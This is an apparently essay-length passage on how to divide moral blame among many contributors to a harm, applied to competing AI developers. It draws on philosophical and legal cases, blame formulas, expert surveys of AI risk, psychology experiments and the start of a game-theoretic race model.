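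The positions differ mainly on whether "it would have happened anyway" reduces blame. Ludwig and Kaiserman think it doesn't in the standard overdetermined cases. Collins and de Haan limit what a loosely connected contributor is to blame for. Most of these views are compatible with Parfit's point that it matters what people had reason to believe when they acted. Alice, Bill and Cecil can't say that they poured the solvent because it would make no difference, since none of them knew about the others. Similarly, a developer that thought it was years ahead can't excuse itself after a disaster on the grounds that three rivals turned out to be just as close.

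Someone who did know about the others may have a better defence, but it is usually a different one. George's colleague argued that the research would go more slowly with George in the post. If that was true and George took the job for that reason, he could say he made things less bad. This is a claim about what he did, and other people can check it. He loses this defence if he works as hard as the other chemist would have.

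There is much more agreement that pivotality matters to what people should do next. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, says that every moral theory should recognise that "making a difference is one important moral consideration". George's decision would be far easier if the laboratory had no other candidate. Even those who reject the excuse completely can still advise a person who cannot prevent a harm alone to spend less effort on withdrawing and more on persuading others.

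Fanciullo, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, suggests that the way to solve such problems is to ensure that each person's act *would* make a difference. Suppose B, C and D bind themselves to stop if A stops. A can then prevent the disaster by stopping, so if it carries on, it can no longer say that the disaster would have happened anyway. A is still not pivotal in the strict sense, because the others' conduct would change along with its own.

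## What must an actor be able to foresee?

Alice, Bill and Cecil each had some reason to think that the solvent could harm the lake's wildlife, but no reason to think that two other people were pouring it in too. If blame depends on what people had reason to believe, as Parfit thought, then whether the three are to blame depends on which beliefs count. A developer that wants to know whether it could be to blame for a future disaster might try to predict the kind of harm, its likelihood, whether its own system would contribute, and what its rivals will do.

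An actor is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen that kind of harm, but philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight must be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas hold that John is to blame for the broken arm only if he could have foreseen an injury of exactly that kind. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough that he could have foreseen that someone might get hurt. The second view seems better, because John would have behaved no worse if Mary had broken her wrist instead.

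An actor doesn't need to know the exact probability of a harm to foresee it. Zimmerman requires only that the actor believe the harm has some chance of happening. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, a more common requirement is that the actor could foresee that its conduct would make the harm *more* likely, since a risk that stays the same whatever one does gives no reason to take precautions. This requirement works when one person acts alone, but if any one of four AI systems is enough to cause a disaster, developer A's project may hardly change the total risk. A could then argue again that the disaster would have happened anyway.

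The actor must also have been able to foresee that its own conduct might contribute to the harm. A cloud provider has an excuse if its customer looked exactly like a weather service but was secretly training a dangerous system. Being able to foresee a possible contribution is enough, though. Alice's solvent made no difference to whether the fish lived, and she did not need to think it would.

How much an actor must foresee about other people depends on how their contributions combine. If one system is enough to cause the disaster, a developer can foresee the harm without thinking about its rivals. If it takes two, the developer must have some reason to think that someone else might build the second. A developer can be to blame without having predicted whether its rivals would have stopped, because that prediction concerns what it could have achieved by stopping, not whether it could foresee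 the harm.

### Actual beliefs and the beliefs an actor should have had

Chockler and Halpern account for foresight numerically through an actor's *degree of blame*, which is its expected degree of responsibility. To calculate it, one lists the situations the actor considered possible before acting, finds the actor's degree of responsibility in each, multiplies that degree by the situation's probability and adds the results.

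Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and none of the men knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But before firing, each man had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

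If exactly one of ten laboratories' systems were going to prove lethal and nobody could tell which, each laboratory would have a degree of blame of 1/10. The nine whose systems proved harmless could not lower their blame by pointing this out afterwards.

An actor's degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks can have a degree of responsibility of 1 but a degree of blame of 0, based on his own beliefs. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs. But the medical literature documents the danger well, so a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high based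 on the beliefs the doctor would then have had.

A third possibility is to use the doctor's beliefs after the death, when the death itself is evidence that the drug was dangerous. Chockler and Halpern report that all three sets of beliefs have uses in legal theory. Actual beliefs matter for judging intent. Beliefs formed afterwards are a poor basis for blame, because they include information that nobody had when it could have helped.

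*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives another reason not to rely on an actor's actual beliefs. A man who has drunk several beers may sincerely think he is safe to drive, but we wouldn't use his estimate of the risk to decide how much to blame him for running someone over.

It is harder to say when someone *should* have known. Suppose John thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet and ignored a warning sign. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such choices *benighting acts*, because they leave people unaware that what they later do is wrong. Zimmerman argues that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew at the time that it was wrong to throw the booklet away, or was to blame for not knowing. The same test then applies to that earlier ignorance,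 and so on. Applied strictly, this argument excuses many people whom almost everyone would blame.

Many philosophers think an actor can be to blame for a harm without consciously foreseeing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who skips part of a pre-flight check without consciously thinking about a crash. She could still be to blame for a crash if she would have mentioned the risk when asked. Certainty isn't necessary either. In a case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man called Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea. The chemist who sold it to him was notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so Dorfman didn't strictly know that it was poison, but he is no less to blame for her death.

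It is practical to judge companies by what they should have believed, because if only their actual beliefs counted, a developer could avoid blame by not testing its systems for dangerous abilities. A developer that tested carefully and found nothing still has a much better excuse than one that never tested.

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) sets a stricter condition, that an agent or group is to blame only if it *knew how* to prevent the outcome. Like the strategy test, this condition excuses each of the four competing developers, however much it knew about the danger.

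### The better the prediction, the weaker the blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure a person's blameworthiness by how much they could have reduced the probability of the harm, with a discount for cost. In one of their examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20 per cent chance of dying. An agent who doesn't pull the lever is not to blame for the five deaths he couldn't prevent. Ignoring costs, his blameworthiness for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

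This works well for one person with a lever, but it assigns almost no blame to the fishermen who ruined their lake, because each rightly expected the others to overfish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it "somewhat disconcerting" that each of N fishermen could get much less than 1/N of the blame. Judging the fishermen by the beliefs they should have had doesn't fix this, because their pessimism was justified.

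Suppose ten actors must all stop to avert a disaster, and one of them thinks that each of the other nine will independently continue with probability *q*. Its stopping would avert the disaster only if the other nine also stop, which by its estimate has probability (1 − *q*)⁹. Ignoring costs, its degree of blameworthiness for continuing equals this probability.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, by contrast, is the actor's degree of responsibility averaged over the possible values of *m*, the number of others who continue. The degree of responsibility for a given *m* is 1/(*m* + 1), so the degree of blame is (1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰)/(10*q*).

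| Chance that each rival continues | Chance of disaster even if the actor stops | Blame by change in probability | Blame as expected responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 61% | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 0.000000001 | 0.11 |

If each of its nine rivals has a 10 per cent chance of continuing, an actor has about a 39 per cent chance of being pivotal. If each has a 50 per cent chance, this falls to about 0.2 per cent. If all ten actors hold that second belief and all continue, their individual grades of responsibility add up to only 0.02, even though everyone could see the disaster coming. Yet it is ordinarily worse to take part in something when one knows it will end badly.

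The last column of the table never falls below 1/10, because an actor with nine determined rivals is only nine changes from being pivotal. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore avoids the paradox, but only by ignoring how unlikely those nine changes are. It also still has the dilution problem, since the minimum would be 1/1,000 with a thousand actors.

As with the four developers, the result depends partly on assuming that the rivals decide independently. If all nine will either stop or continue together, with equal probability, the actor's chance of being pivotal is 50 per cent rather than 0.2 per cent. An actor that could have learned this, perhaps by talking to its rivals, can't defend itself with a calculation that treats their decisions as independent. But if there is good evidence that the rivals will all continue, as some economic models of AI races predict, the actor's chance of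 being pivotal is low even though their decisions are correlated.

### Judging the group first

As a remedy, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest first judging the fishermen as a single agent. Friedenberg and Halpern's method of group blame does this, then divides the group's blame among its members.

Judging the group first reverses the paradox for the ten actors. If each has a 10 per cent chance of continuing, the disaster has a 65 per cent chance of happening. If they could have made a free and completely reliable agreement to stop, the group's blameworthiness is 0.65 and each member's share is 0.065. If each has a 50 per cent chance of continuing, the group's blameworthiness rises to 0.999 and each share to about 0.1, because they had more to gain from an agreement.

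Friedenberg and Halpern find the same pattern in their committee of seven, which fails to pass a bill. One opponent thought that each other member had a 60 per cent chance of voting for it, and that social pressure could raise this. Another thought the chance was only 40 per cent but had the same beliefs about pressure. The more pessimistic opponent gets a grade of about 0.125, and the other gets about 0.073. The pessimist is more to blame because applying pressure was more urgent. If the starting chance were so low that pressure could hardly have worked, blame would fall again.

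So the excuse changes from "the others would have continued" to "we could not have reached an agreement". This is an improvement because outsiders can check whether anyone proposed talks, who refused, and what an inspection scheme would have cost. A company that made a serious offer and got no answer has a better excuse than one that assumed the answer would be no.

The method still needs a set of beliefs, and a group of rivals has none of its own. Friedenberg and Halpern say that it is "certainly not clear" what the beliefs of a group should be, and allow the calculation to use one member's beliefs or those that society thinks reasonable. The choice could matter a lot. Using the beliefs of a developer that thinks a treaty is impossible to verify would give the whole industry a low degree of blame, while using those of an inspector who knows how to verify one would give it a high degree.

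### Earlier choices and readiness to contribute

An actor with almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe may have had a better chance earlier. Suppose that developer A can avert a disaster by stopping only if all nine of its rivals also stop. Each rival independently had a 10 per cent chance of continuing until A released an early product, which raised that chance to 50 per cent. The release therefore cut A's chance of averting the disaster by stopping from 39 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Judged by that chance, A is not very blameworthy for continuing after the release, but it may be to blame for the release itself if it could have foreseen how its rivals would respond.

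This is like tracing John's ignorance back to the booklet he threw away, and it has similar limits. People usually know less about the danger at the earlier stage. The earlier choice may also have been overdetermined, if another company was about to release the same product. And the approach doesn't apply to a developer that joined a race after it had become unstoppable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops advanced AI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would go on without him. Someone with that belief could be right that the others would continue and still be choosing to join them.

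In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) considers the chance of *causing* the harm as well as the chance that the harm happens. If two assassins are each certain that the other will shoot, neither can make the victim's death less likely by holding back, so neither is responsible on a test based only on the probability of death. Beckers finds this unacceptable. On his definition, each assassin who shoots is responsible, because he could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it more likely.

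Braham and van Hees had based responsibility on the chance of contributing to a harm, but Beckers shows that this cannot be the only consideration. In his example, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. The assassin who controls the second switch thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first will be on. Turning on his own switch makes the explosion certain. But the bomb is wired so that, if the first switch is on, leaving the second off helps to set off one of the detonators. Turning it on therefore cuts his chance of being a cause from 60 to 40 per cent. If responsibility depended only on this chance, he would be excused for guaranteeing the explosion. Beckers therefore puts reducing the probability of the harm first, and reducing the chance of causing it second.

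He also defines a degree of responsibility that adds the two effects, with a weight α for the second. Each of the ten actors is certain to be a cause if it continues and certain not to be if it stops, so its degree is (1 − *q*)⁹ + α. If α is 0.5, the degree is 0.89 when each rival has a 10 per cent chance of continuing, and just over 0.5 when each has a 50 or 90 per cent chance. The degree never falls below α, however many others there are and however likely they are to continue. But the theory doesn't specify α, so it guarantees some responsibility without determining how much.

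The order of Beckers's two conditions also creates a large loophole for AI companies. Suppose a careful laboratory believes that its presence makes a disaster less likely, even by a tenth of a percentage point, because its customers would otherwise go to reckless rivals. By its own estimate, it minimises the probability of disaster by continuing, so on Beckers's definition it has no responsibility, even if its own system causes the disaster. Its responsibility then depends on whether it should have believed that it was helping, and companies have a strong incentive to believe this.

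One could instead blame an actor for being ready to contribute. A natural test is whether it would have continued even if the decision had been entirely its own. This avoids the paradox because it doesn't depend on what the rivals were likely to do. Quality-of-will theories similarly base blame on a person's indifference to what matters morally. The philosopher Neil Levy objects that these theories confuse being bad with being blameworthy. Readiness alone is also the wrong basis for blaming someone for a particular disaster, since a company whose project collapsed early may have been just as ready as the company that caused the disaster.

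Beckers's approach is the most convincing for actors that did contribute, provided that those who claim to be making things safer must meet a demanding standard of evidence. It should be combined with group blame, which covers the separate failure to seek an agreement. Neither degree of blame falls to zero just because the others were certain to continue.

### The kind of harm and its exact course

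In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council in London held that a careless defendant is liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. In 1951, furnace oil from the ship *Wagon Mound* had spilled into Sydney Harbour and drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The oil caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council therefore decided that the operator was not liable for the fire.

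*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows that the exact course of events need not be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps, which fell into the hole, and the escaping paraffin vapour exploded. He fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords imposed liability even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because a child playing with a paraffin lamp could foreseeably get burned. The defendant also need not have foreseen how extensive the harm would be.

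The outcome under this rule depends on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. There was no harmful splash, but shortly afterwards a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn another man. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, because it could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. If the judges had described the harm as a burn from hot liquid, as *Hughes* seems to suggest, the result would probably have been different.

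How likely a harm must be before someone has to guard against it depends partly on what the precaution costs. In the second case about the *Wagon Mound* fire, the owners of two damaged ships sued separately, and on the evidence in their case, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have seen a small but real risk of fire. In 1966 the Privy Council held the ship's operator liable. A reasonable person may sometimes disregard a small risk if avoiding it would be expensive, but letting the oil escape had no benefit.

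Suppose an AI developer foresees that a customer might use its model to help make a biological weapon, but thieves steal the model and use it that way instead. The developer could not plausibly say that the harm was of a different kind from the one it foresaw. But if it foresaw only that the model would spread false information, and the model helped to start a pandemic, its position would be more like that of the ship's operator in the first *Wagon Mound* case.

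### Is an AI catastrophe foreseeable?

An AI catastrophe is foreseeable in this sense if there is good evidence that a particular kind of harm is a serious possibility and that the developer's systems could contribute to it. Experts don't have to agree on its probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues provide some of the most detailed recent evidence in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, so that the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

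The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional precautions. Their average estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to about 12 per cent. This reduction matters for blame because the precautions in *The Wagon Mound* cases were worth taking only if they would have reduced the risk. But the experts judged precautions by companies and governments in general, so their estimates don't show how much one developer could have reduced the risk.

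"Catastrophe" was also defined broadly. It included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, a threshold lower than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The 21 per cent figure is therefore not the chance of a million deaths, still less of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions gave much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. They also describe their own percentages as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

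Experts disagree much more about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups' answers to similar questions about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. An audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before it began, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual experts' estimates, which range from effectively zero to 99.9 per cent. Many of these estimates have no time frame, and some are for extinction while others are for a permanent loss of control.

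Estimates from AI systems vary far less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. This agreement does little to settle the probability, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and their estimates are therefore not independent.

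The case against foreseeability rests on uncertainty about how AI could cause extinction, as well as on the wide spread of the estimates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the possibilities deserve study but are not established forecasts. A path to extinction has several steps: an AI system causes harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and humanity cannot recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) observes that warnings of extinction are mostly vague and lack concrete steps from today's systems to disaster. A developer could reasonably ask what it was supposed to foresee, and which of the estimates between zero and 99.9 per cent it should have believed.

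This objection is strong against any particular estimate of the risk, but weaker against the claim that the risk was serious enough to require precautions. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the sceptics are right to put the risk at 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that more worried experts are right to put it at 20 per cent. Its own estimate should then be about 2.1 per cent, which is very high for the death of everyone. To ignore the danger, it would have to be almost certain that the worried experts were wrong. But the same arithmetic would give weight to any alarming claim that a few experts support, so it matters whether they can explain how the harm would happen.

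AI developers can foresee some kinds of catastrophic harm. Chin sets out the steps that could lead to harm for six kinds of catastrophic risk. For biological weapons, a model has the relevant knowledge, someone uses it to make and release a pathogen, and many people die. Leading developers already test their models for abilities related to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action, so they can hardly say that they could not have foreseen the kinds of harm they were testing for. For extinction through a loss of control, the later steps are much more speculative, and a developer has a better argument that informed people could reasonably have discounted the danger.

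Some developers would find it harder than others to argue that they did not foresee a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". After such a catastrophe, neither company could claim that the possibility had never occurred to it. But if only actual beliefs counted, companies that spoke openly about the danger would be easier to blame than those that kept quiet. Judging all companies by what they should have believed removes this incentive to keep quiet.

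## How do people and experts divide responsibility in practice?

Many of the arguments so far depend on people's reactions to particular cases. Björnsson, for example, asked people about the three boat owners and relied on their responses. Psychologists have collected such reactions more systematically, mostly by asking people to assign blame or credit to members of small teams.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe an early experiment called the triangle game. Each participant and three imaginary teammates estimated the number of triangles in a complex figure under time pressure. The participant then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. In one version, the team won if at least one player got the exact answer. In another, it lost if any player was wrong by more than two. Participants gave each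 successful player less credit when more players succeeded in the first version, and each unsuccessful player less blame when more failed in the second. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make a player pivotal, predicted the ratings better than a yes-or-no test of whether the player was pivotal.

A much simpler theory could explain the same pattern. Every player had the same task, so if people divided a fixed amount of blame equally among those who failed, each would also get less blame as more players failed.

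### Four chefs and a bad meal

*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) separated the two theories by giving team members different roles. In the first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about a cooking show in which two chefs make starters, a third makes the main dish and a fourth makes the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter are good. The students rated how much each chef was to blame when the team lost. In the second experiment, 61 students in London did the same for a team with the same structure, whose members had to click on a moving dot.

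The table gives the average blame for one of the starter chefs, or the equivalent player, who failed every time.

| Who succeeded | Changes needed to make this member pivotal | 1/(k+1) | Blame, first experiment (7-point scale) | Blame, second experiment (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The other starter chef | 3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| The main-dish chef | 1 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
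| The main-dish and dessert chefs | 0 | 1 | – | 6.95 |

How much people blamed a chef who failed depended on which colleague succeeded. They blamed the first chef less when a second chef made a good starter, because the first chef's failure then mattered less, but a good main dish had no such effect. People were therefore not simply dividing blame among those who failed.

The formula fits less well in other respects. Under the formula, a good main dish should increase the starter chef's blame because it brings the chef one step closer to being pivotal, but the change was not significant in either experiment. Blame rose clearly only when the chef was actually pivotal. The ratings also varied much less than the formula's grades. Between the second and last rows of the table, the grade quadruples while the average rating less than doubles.

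Another discrepancy led Zultan and colleagues to revise the formula. When all four chefs failed, each was two changes from being pivotal, yet people blamed the main-dish and dessert chefs more than the other two. There is only one way to make a starter chef pivotal in two changes, which is to imagine a good main dish and a good dessert. There are two ways for the dessert chef, because either starter could have been good. The revised formula therefore replaces k with

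N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes along each separate route to being pivotal. The dessert chef has two routes of two changes each, so N is 1 and the grade is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

They tested the revision on 40 Americans recruited online. The new team could win only if member D succeeded, along with either C or both A and B. When all four failed, C and D were each one change from being pivotal, but D could also become pivotal by a second, longer route. The original formula gives both 1/2, whereas the revised one gives D 0.6. People did blame D more, averaging 19.25 out of 20 against 15.35 for C and about 13 each for A and B. But blame for C fell to 11.87 when B succeeded, which neither formula predicts.

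In the seven-actor case of the cloud provider P, the revised formula gives 0.70 to the independent developer D4, 0.67 to P and 0.40 to P's customer D1, the same order as their Shapley values. But the formula gives strange results as a case grows. P's grade stays at 0.67 when the fifth developer, D5, joins, and rises to 0.73 when a similar sixth one does, because the number of ways to make P pivotal doubles each time. Strangers' recklessness should not increase P's responsibility, just as it should not dilute it. The formula describes judgements about teams of four and may not extend to an industry.

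### How important someone seemed beforehand

People also distinguish between actors who are equally pivotal. If several bystanders watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped, and nobody helps, each is pivotal and so has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there are. Yet a lone bystander who does nothing seems more responsible than one in a crowd. Lagnado and colleagues explain this difference by *criticality*, or how important a person seems for the outcome before anyone has acted.

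Their experiment varied criticality and pivotality separately. Forty people, again recruited online, first rated how critical a player, A, was in dot-clicking teams of different sizes and structures. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a simple rule: a player is fully critical if the team can't win without that player, and otherwise shares the criticality equally with everyone who could do the same job. The participants then saw how each team had done and rated A's responsibility for the result.

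Four situations kept A equally critical but varied how close A was to being pivotal. A's average rating was 48 when A was two changes away from being pivotal, 58 when A was one change away, and 82 and 90 in the two situations where A was already pivotal. In other situations, A's distance from being pivotal stayed the same, and the rating was higher when A was more critical. It rose from 31 to 54 at two changes away and from 25 to 66 at one change away.

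Lagnado and colleagues compared several models with all the responsibility ratings:

| Model | Correlation with ratings | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being pivotal, judged beforehand | 0.59 | 24.4 |
| Criticality, by the simple rule | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| Pivotal or not | 0.74 | 36.1 |
| 1/(k+1) | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Criticality and pivotal or not | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| Criticality and 1/(k+1) | 0.90 | 10.8 |

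Criticality adds something that neither measure of pivotality captures. The combined model's better fit doesn't seem to come mainly from having more parameters to adjust, since combining the two measures of pivotality with each other gave a correlation of only 0.74.

The table is weaker evidence for the exact fractions. Adding criticality to the yes-or-no test works almost as well as adding it to 1/(k+1), and the two measures of pivotality gave very similar predictions for the situations in this experiment. The main reason to prefer the graded version is that people held A substantially responsible even when A was not pivotal, which the yes-or-no test can't explain. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes the measure as matching people's judgements "at a qualitative level", which is about as much as these results support.

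Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) found in *Making a positive difference* that judgements of criticality are closely linked to thinking about responsibility. People may partly decide how critical someone is by considering how responsible that person would be, in which case criticality isn't a fully independent explanation of blame.

One result from the 2013 experiment is directly relevant to the four AI developers, any one of whose systems is enough for a disaster. If success means averting the disaster, they are like a team that wins only if every member succeeds. When all four members of such a team failed, participants held A more responsible than when all four failed at a task that any one of them could have completed. The formula predicts the reverse, since A's degree of responsibility is 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Participants apparently gave more weight to the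 team's need for A than to A's inability to win alone.

The same developers can also be described as a team that "succeeded" in building a disastrous system, which any one of them could have done alone. Each then looks dispensable, and the combined model assigns each less responsibility, although the event is the same and the degree is 1/4 under both descriptions. So people may blame the developers more for failing to avert a disaster than for causing it. This is only a prediction, because the experiments involved games rather than disasters.

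These games are very different from a catastrophe. A player who clicks slowly has done nothing wrong, and Zultan and colleagues deliberately left out what the players knew and intended. Participants also compared several results of the same kind of game, which may have encouraged them to look for differences.

Even if people judged real disasters in the same way, they could be wrong. They may blame each person less as more people take part because they understand something about responsibility, or because of the same habit of mind that makes bystanders wait for someone else to act. Ludwig's argument about the ten killers, who can't reduce their guilt by recruiting more attackers, favours the second explanation. Experiments can show how closely a formula matches ordinary judgements, but deciding whether to keep or correct those judgements requires an argument like Ludwig's.

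### What AI experts expect of each actor

The experiments concern backward-looking responsibility for a result, whereas Saeri and colleagues surveyed AI experts about forward-looking responsibility for addressing risks. Experts from 37 countries rated seven kinds of actor on each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

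Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things. *Obligation* is how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk, *capability* is how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so, and *causal influence* is how far it causes or contributes to the harm. Experts gave each actor one rating covering all three.

| Actor | Responsibility for addressing the risks |
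|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | Median of 4–5 for nearly all 24 risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4–5 for most risks |
| Deployers, who put AI into products and services | Moderate to high for many risks |
| Infrastructure providers, who supply computing or data | Moderate to high for many risks, but comparatively low overall |
| Users | At most moderate |
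| People affected by AI who may not use it themselves | Median of 2–3 for most risks |

The middle of this ranking is less clear than the two ends. Saeri and colleagues report at most moderate responsibility for users in their results, but in their discussion they describe users, deployers and infrastructure providers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts also agreed more about who was primarily responsible than about who was moderately responsible.

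The experts' comments show why developers scored highly. One pointed out that developers decide a model's design and default settings, which affect everything built on it. Another compared them to social media platforms, which are better placed to stop false information than the individuals who share it. The experts who disagreed mostly argued that responsibility belongs to whoever decides how to use a technology. One thought that holding chatbot makers responsible for lost call-centre jobs made no more sense than holding solar cell makers responsible for lost mining jobs.

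One expert objected to the high rating for governments on different grounds, arguing that calling regulators responsible for AI-enabled fraud is like calling judges responsible for crimes, because a regulator's job is to make others address the risk. This seems right about blame for the fraud itself, but a regulator that never required anyone to address the risk would still have failed at its own job. Another expert came close to calling governance actors pivotal in the case of AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, considering them the only actors able to defuse a race efficiently, particularly between countries.

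### Why infrastructure providers rank low

The comparatively low rating for infrastructure providers may not conflict with the case of P, whose power to prevent the catastrophe was far greater than any customer's, because the survey did not measure that power. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be pivotal. An expert who privately gave a cloud provider 5 for capability, 2 for obligation and 2 for causal influence might settle on an overall rating of 3, and so might one who gave it 3 for each.

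The definition of capability may also have lowered the rating. It refers to specialised skills and resources for addressing a risk, but P needs no expertise in AI safety to stop supplying computers. Causal influence is also ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues describe it in their introduction as allowing a harm to happen by failing to act, which is close to being pivotal. Their fuller definition covers only causing or contributing to the harm, and a developer can rank above its cloud provider on that definition, just as lightning can rank above oxygen as a cause of a forest fire.

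The category also includes both companies that supply data and companies that supply computing, and some experts commented that the two have different responsibilities. The 24 risks vary even more. Withholding computing could stop someone from training a dangerous model, but it is a poor remedy for discrimination in hiring or for people who rely too much on a chatbot. P's high score came from a single kind of catastrophe and an assumption that its three customers had no other supplier. An expert who expected them to find another cloud provider would reasonably give P less responsibility.

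Some of the disagreement was about values. One expert could not see how to hold infrastructure providers responsible for anything without giving up privacy entirely, presumably because they would have to monitor their customers. Another replied that these companies are not neutral, since they choose which models and safety checks to offer and at what price. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. They think how someone rates infrastructure providers depends partly on how much weight that person gives to distant causes compared with close ones, which more data can't settle.

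The survey recorded only a combined rating, so it can't show which of these explanations matters most. A better survey would have separate questions about what a cloud provider could prevent by refusing service, how likely its customers would be to find another supplier, and what the provider ought to do given those answers. AI experts have authority on the first two questions but less on the third, because knowing how models work doesn't make someone an expert on how to divide duties. They could also see one another's ratings and reasons after the first round, so their agreement isn't entirely independent evidence.

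Expert opinion can still affect who is responsible, because expectations partly create responsibilities, as in the case of the neighbour's plant. If a developer knows that experts and governments expect it to control a risk, it can't easily claim afterwards that it thought the job was someone else's. A cloud provider could claim this more plausibly, even if it could have stopped three dangerous projects.

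## Can one actor's restraint change the course of an AI race?

The test of whether developer A is pivotal assumes that its rivals would act the same whether or not A stopped. But they could take A's halt as a sign that the danger is real, or they could rush to win its customers. The effect of A's stopping therefore depends on how they would react, and researchers have recently built several models to try to predict this.

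Researchers solve most of the models by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. If the only equilibrium in a two-developer race is for both to race, a developer that stops should expect its rival to continue. If pausing together is also an equilibrium, a rival that trusts the developer to stay stopped has good reason to stop too.

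### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every cognitive task that people can. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I* and may win a prize *V*. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

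- **Leader:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)*D*

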